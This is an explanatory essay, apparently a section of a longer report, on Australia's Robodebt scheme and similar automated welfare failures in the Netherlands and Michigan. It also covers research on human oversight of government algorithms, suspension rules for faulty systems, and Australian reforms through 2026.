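Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how hard this was. From late 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week about income up to five years old. Its website advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

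Many people never responded, including about 60% in the 2015 pilots, often because the department had an old address. When the software received no response, it used averaging. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would spread it over the year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

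The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people had little to base an appeal on. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts during this phase. Private collectors working on commission then pursued the debts. To meet the requirements for a contestable decision, a housing office would have to give its reasons, keep a usable record and continue payments during an appeal.

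### Why warnings and lost appeals did not stop it

Officials received clear warnings that averaging was unlawful, starting before the scheme existed. The table follows the Attorney-General's Department summary of the Commission's findings.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services staff removed all mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
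| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | The permanent head had staff stop work on it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the law | Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then explained it away with a false account |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and continued averaging |
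| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view | The government announced the end of averaging as the only basis for a debt eight weeks later |

The tribunal is the most instructive failure because several of its members correctly set aside debts for lack of proof. The department corrected those people's cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. Decisions at this level of the tribunal were unpublished, so later claimants could not cite them, and an appeal would have risked a public ruling. When Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, the department similarly recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second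 case, brought by Deanna Amato, led to a court declaration that November.

The Ombudsman's investigation made the scheme harder to stop. His April 2017 report said the system's debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited it for years to answer critics.

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.772 billion over its life, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The suicides associated with the scheme were a worse loss. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths.

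### Similar failures in the Netherlands and Michigan

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It also used a risk model in which not being Dutch could raise a parent's score. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families. That year, one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. Parents who appealed usually lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned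 in January 2021. Later that year, the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

In Michigan, software called MiDAS began deciding in October 2013 whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it could find them guilty if they didn't answer in time. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted claimants' allegations that the system spread their earnings evenly over a calendar quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. A state review concluded that 93% of the 22,427 fraud findings the software had made on its own were wrong. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state, which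 later agreed to pay $20 million.

| System | Requirement that would have caught the fault | Who could have applied it | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No debt without evidence of income in each fortnight | Ministers and department heads | The promised savings depended on averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Any repayment must be proportionate to the mistake | The tax authority, ministers and the courts | They read the law as all or nothing, at a time of political pressure over fraud |
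| MiDAS | A person must find evidence of intent before alleging fraud | Managers of the unemployment agency | They had set up the process to run without staff |

### When ministers or managers want the outcome

Some of Robodebt's faults came from carelessness. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Nobody had tested the screens on users before the launch. No minister wanted these faults, and a team that followed Dainow and Brey's tasks would probably have found them.

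Income averaging was different because Robodebt's savings depended on it. Ethics by design mainly works by giving people information while they can still change the plan, and the officials behind Robodebt already had the lawyers' advice and the 95% figure by the end of 2014. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. The Commission found that he later allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. A development team raising the same objection would have been reporting to the people who had already set it aside.

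Requirements can still constrain determined managers if somebody outside their control sees the evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet with the proposal. Under that rule, the other ministers would have read the 2014 advice that the scheme needed new legislation. They might have approved the scheme anyway, but they would have had to ask parliament to change the law, and the Commission expected opposition in parliament and from the public.

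Ethics by design therefore protects much better against carelessness than against deliberate wrongdoing. It also helps honest officials inside a bad project. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. If a published rule had required evidence for each fortnight of every debt, she could have reported a breach of that rule instead of only giving her opinion. Her managers could have ignored that too, but an auditor or a court could have acted on it more easily.

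### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Governments often respond to failures like these by promising that a human will check the decisions. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers oversight most important while a system is running, because a reviewer can still act before the output takes effect.

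Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they assume, without testing it, that people can do the oversight required, although the evidence suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight reassures the public and lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms without fixing them.

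Robodebt supports the second argument. After the public outcry, the minister in charge required a manual step before the software could average anyone's income. This involved staff in the process, but they still had to apply the same unlawful rule. The Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews in the version of the scheme that began in early 2017. In the following years, averaging contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts.

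Research on Green's first argument is more mixed. Several studies found that reviewers did badly:

- **Bail decisions:** Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared American judges' overrides with an algorithm's predictions of misconduct. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better.
- **Hiring and lending:** The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, published in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair one's.
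- **Many kinds of task:** Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions.

Other studies found that reviewers can help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 20% with such an algorithm alone and 9% when staff used it to make the decisions. In experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that Dutch participants,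 including 1,345 civil servants, trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made them more careful.

The hotline staff probably did well because they had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had told them. A Robodebt officer who saw only an annual total could not tell that the average was wrong. Reviewers also need control over what happens after their review. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented cases from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected version still reached the court.

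Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting it. One objection is that this holds new systems to a higher standard than old ones, since few agencies have tested their caseworkers working without an algorithm. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found bias. Still, testing reviewers is cheap compared with refunding hundreds of thousands of people, and the housing office could do it every year with the planted errors from its acceptance test.

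### Deciding in advance when to stop

An appeal corrects only one decision, even when the error comes from a rule applied to many people. The Commission concluded that individual rights of review could have no effect on a failure as large as Robodebt. An agency that loses an appeal should therefore check whether the mistake was specific to that person. If the tribunal has rejected the rule itself, the agency should either appeal or stop using the rule and re-examine every case decided under it.

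Appeals also give a poor estimate of the error rate, because people who don't understand a notice rarely contest it. A random sample is better. Suppose that every month the housing office picks 200 of its software's recommendations, and a caseworker who has not seen them works out the right answers by hand. If ten or more are wrong, the office suspends the software. With a true error rate of 2%, this would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 100. With an error rate of 10%, it would happen in the first month more than 99% of the time. (The figures are illustrative, and the office would have to decide how many errors it could accept.)

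Someone who doesn't have to meet a savings target should have the power to suspend the system. In Australia, the Ombudsman could investigate and report, and the tribunal could set aside individual debts, but only the government or a court could end the scheme. In Amsterdam, the politician responsible for Smart Check was willing to stop it.

The person in charge should also set conditions for restarting a suspended system. From February to August 2017 the Australian department suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not finished their reviews. It then resumed without resolving whether averaging was lawful. A useful condition would have been a published legal opinion, or a new sample with an acceptable error rate.

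If software only recommends stopping payments, switching it off means that some wrong payments continue for a while. If it approves payments, switching it off may make people wait longer for rent money, so the office needs enough trained caseworkers to take over. The Commission recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while a person disputes what they owe, unless the law expressly allows it.

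### What Australia changed

The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted, or accepted in principle, all the recommendations except a closing suggestion about access to Cabinet documents. The Canberra Times' *Fine robodebt sentiments may not prevent a repeat* reports that the government conceded the recommendations would not be enough on their own to prevent another Robodebt.

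Some of the changes address particular failures. Rishworth, then social services minister, announced more money for the Ombudsman and the return of the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decisions. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, so an agency can no longer hide a defeat like the one in March 2017. In 2024 an official inquiry also found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times in total.

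The general law on automated decisions has taken longer. The government promised a framework in 2023, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and explanations, generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and prohibit unlawful automation. The duties to assess and explain would probably matter more than the prohibition, since Robodebt was already unlawful.

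From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the personal data they use in substantially automated decisions. Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after robodebt* described the plan in 2023. Like an algorithm register, these disclosures will help journalists and advocates more than someone who has just received a debt notice.

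Australia's policy on responsible AI in government, in force since September 2024, requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI. A version that took effect in December 2025 added impact assessments and internal registers for some uses. These duties are sensible, but they might not have applied to Robodebt. The policy uses an international definition under which an AI system infers how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division.

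In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney judges that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such harm. He writes from experience, having ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in March 2017.

Robodebt victims were still waiting for some of their compensation in 2026. The government had agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second class action. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. In September 2026, parliament passed the law exempting the payments from tax, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

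Later reviews found related faults in other parts of the welfare system. In 2023 the Ombudsman reported that from 2003 to 2020 officials had spread people's pay across reporting periods when a payslip covered parts of two fortnights. As with Robodebt, the calculation had no proper legal basis, though the errors were usually smaller. In 2025 he reported on a system that enforces jobseekers' obligations. A law change in April 2022 had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody had changed the automated process to let them use it. The agencies cancelled 964 people's payments before they paused such cancellations in July 2024.
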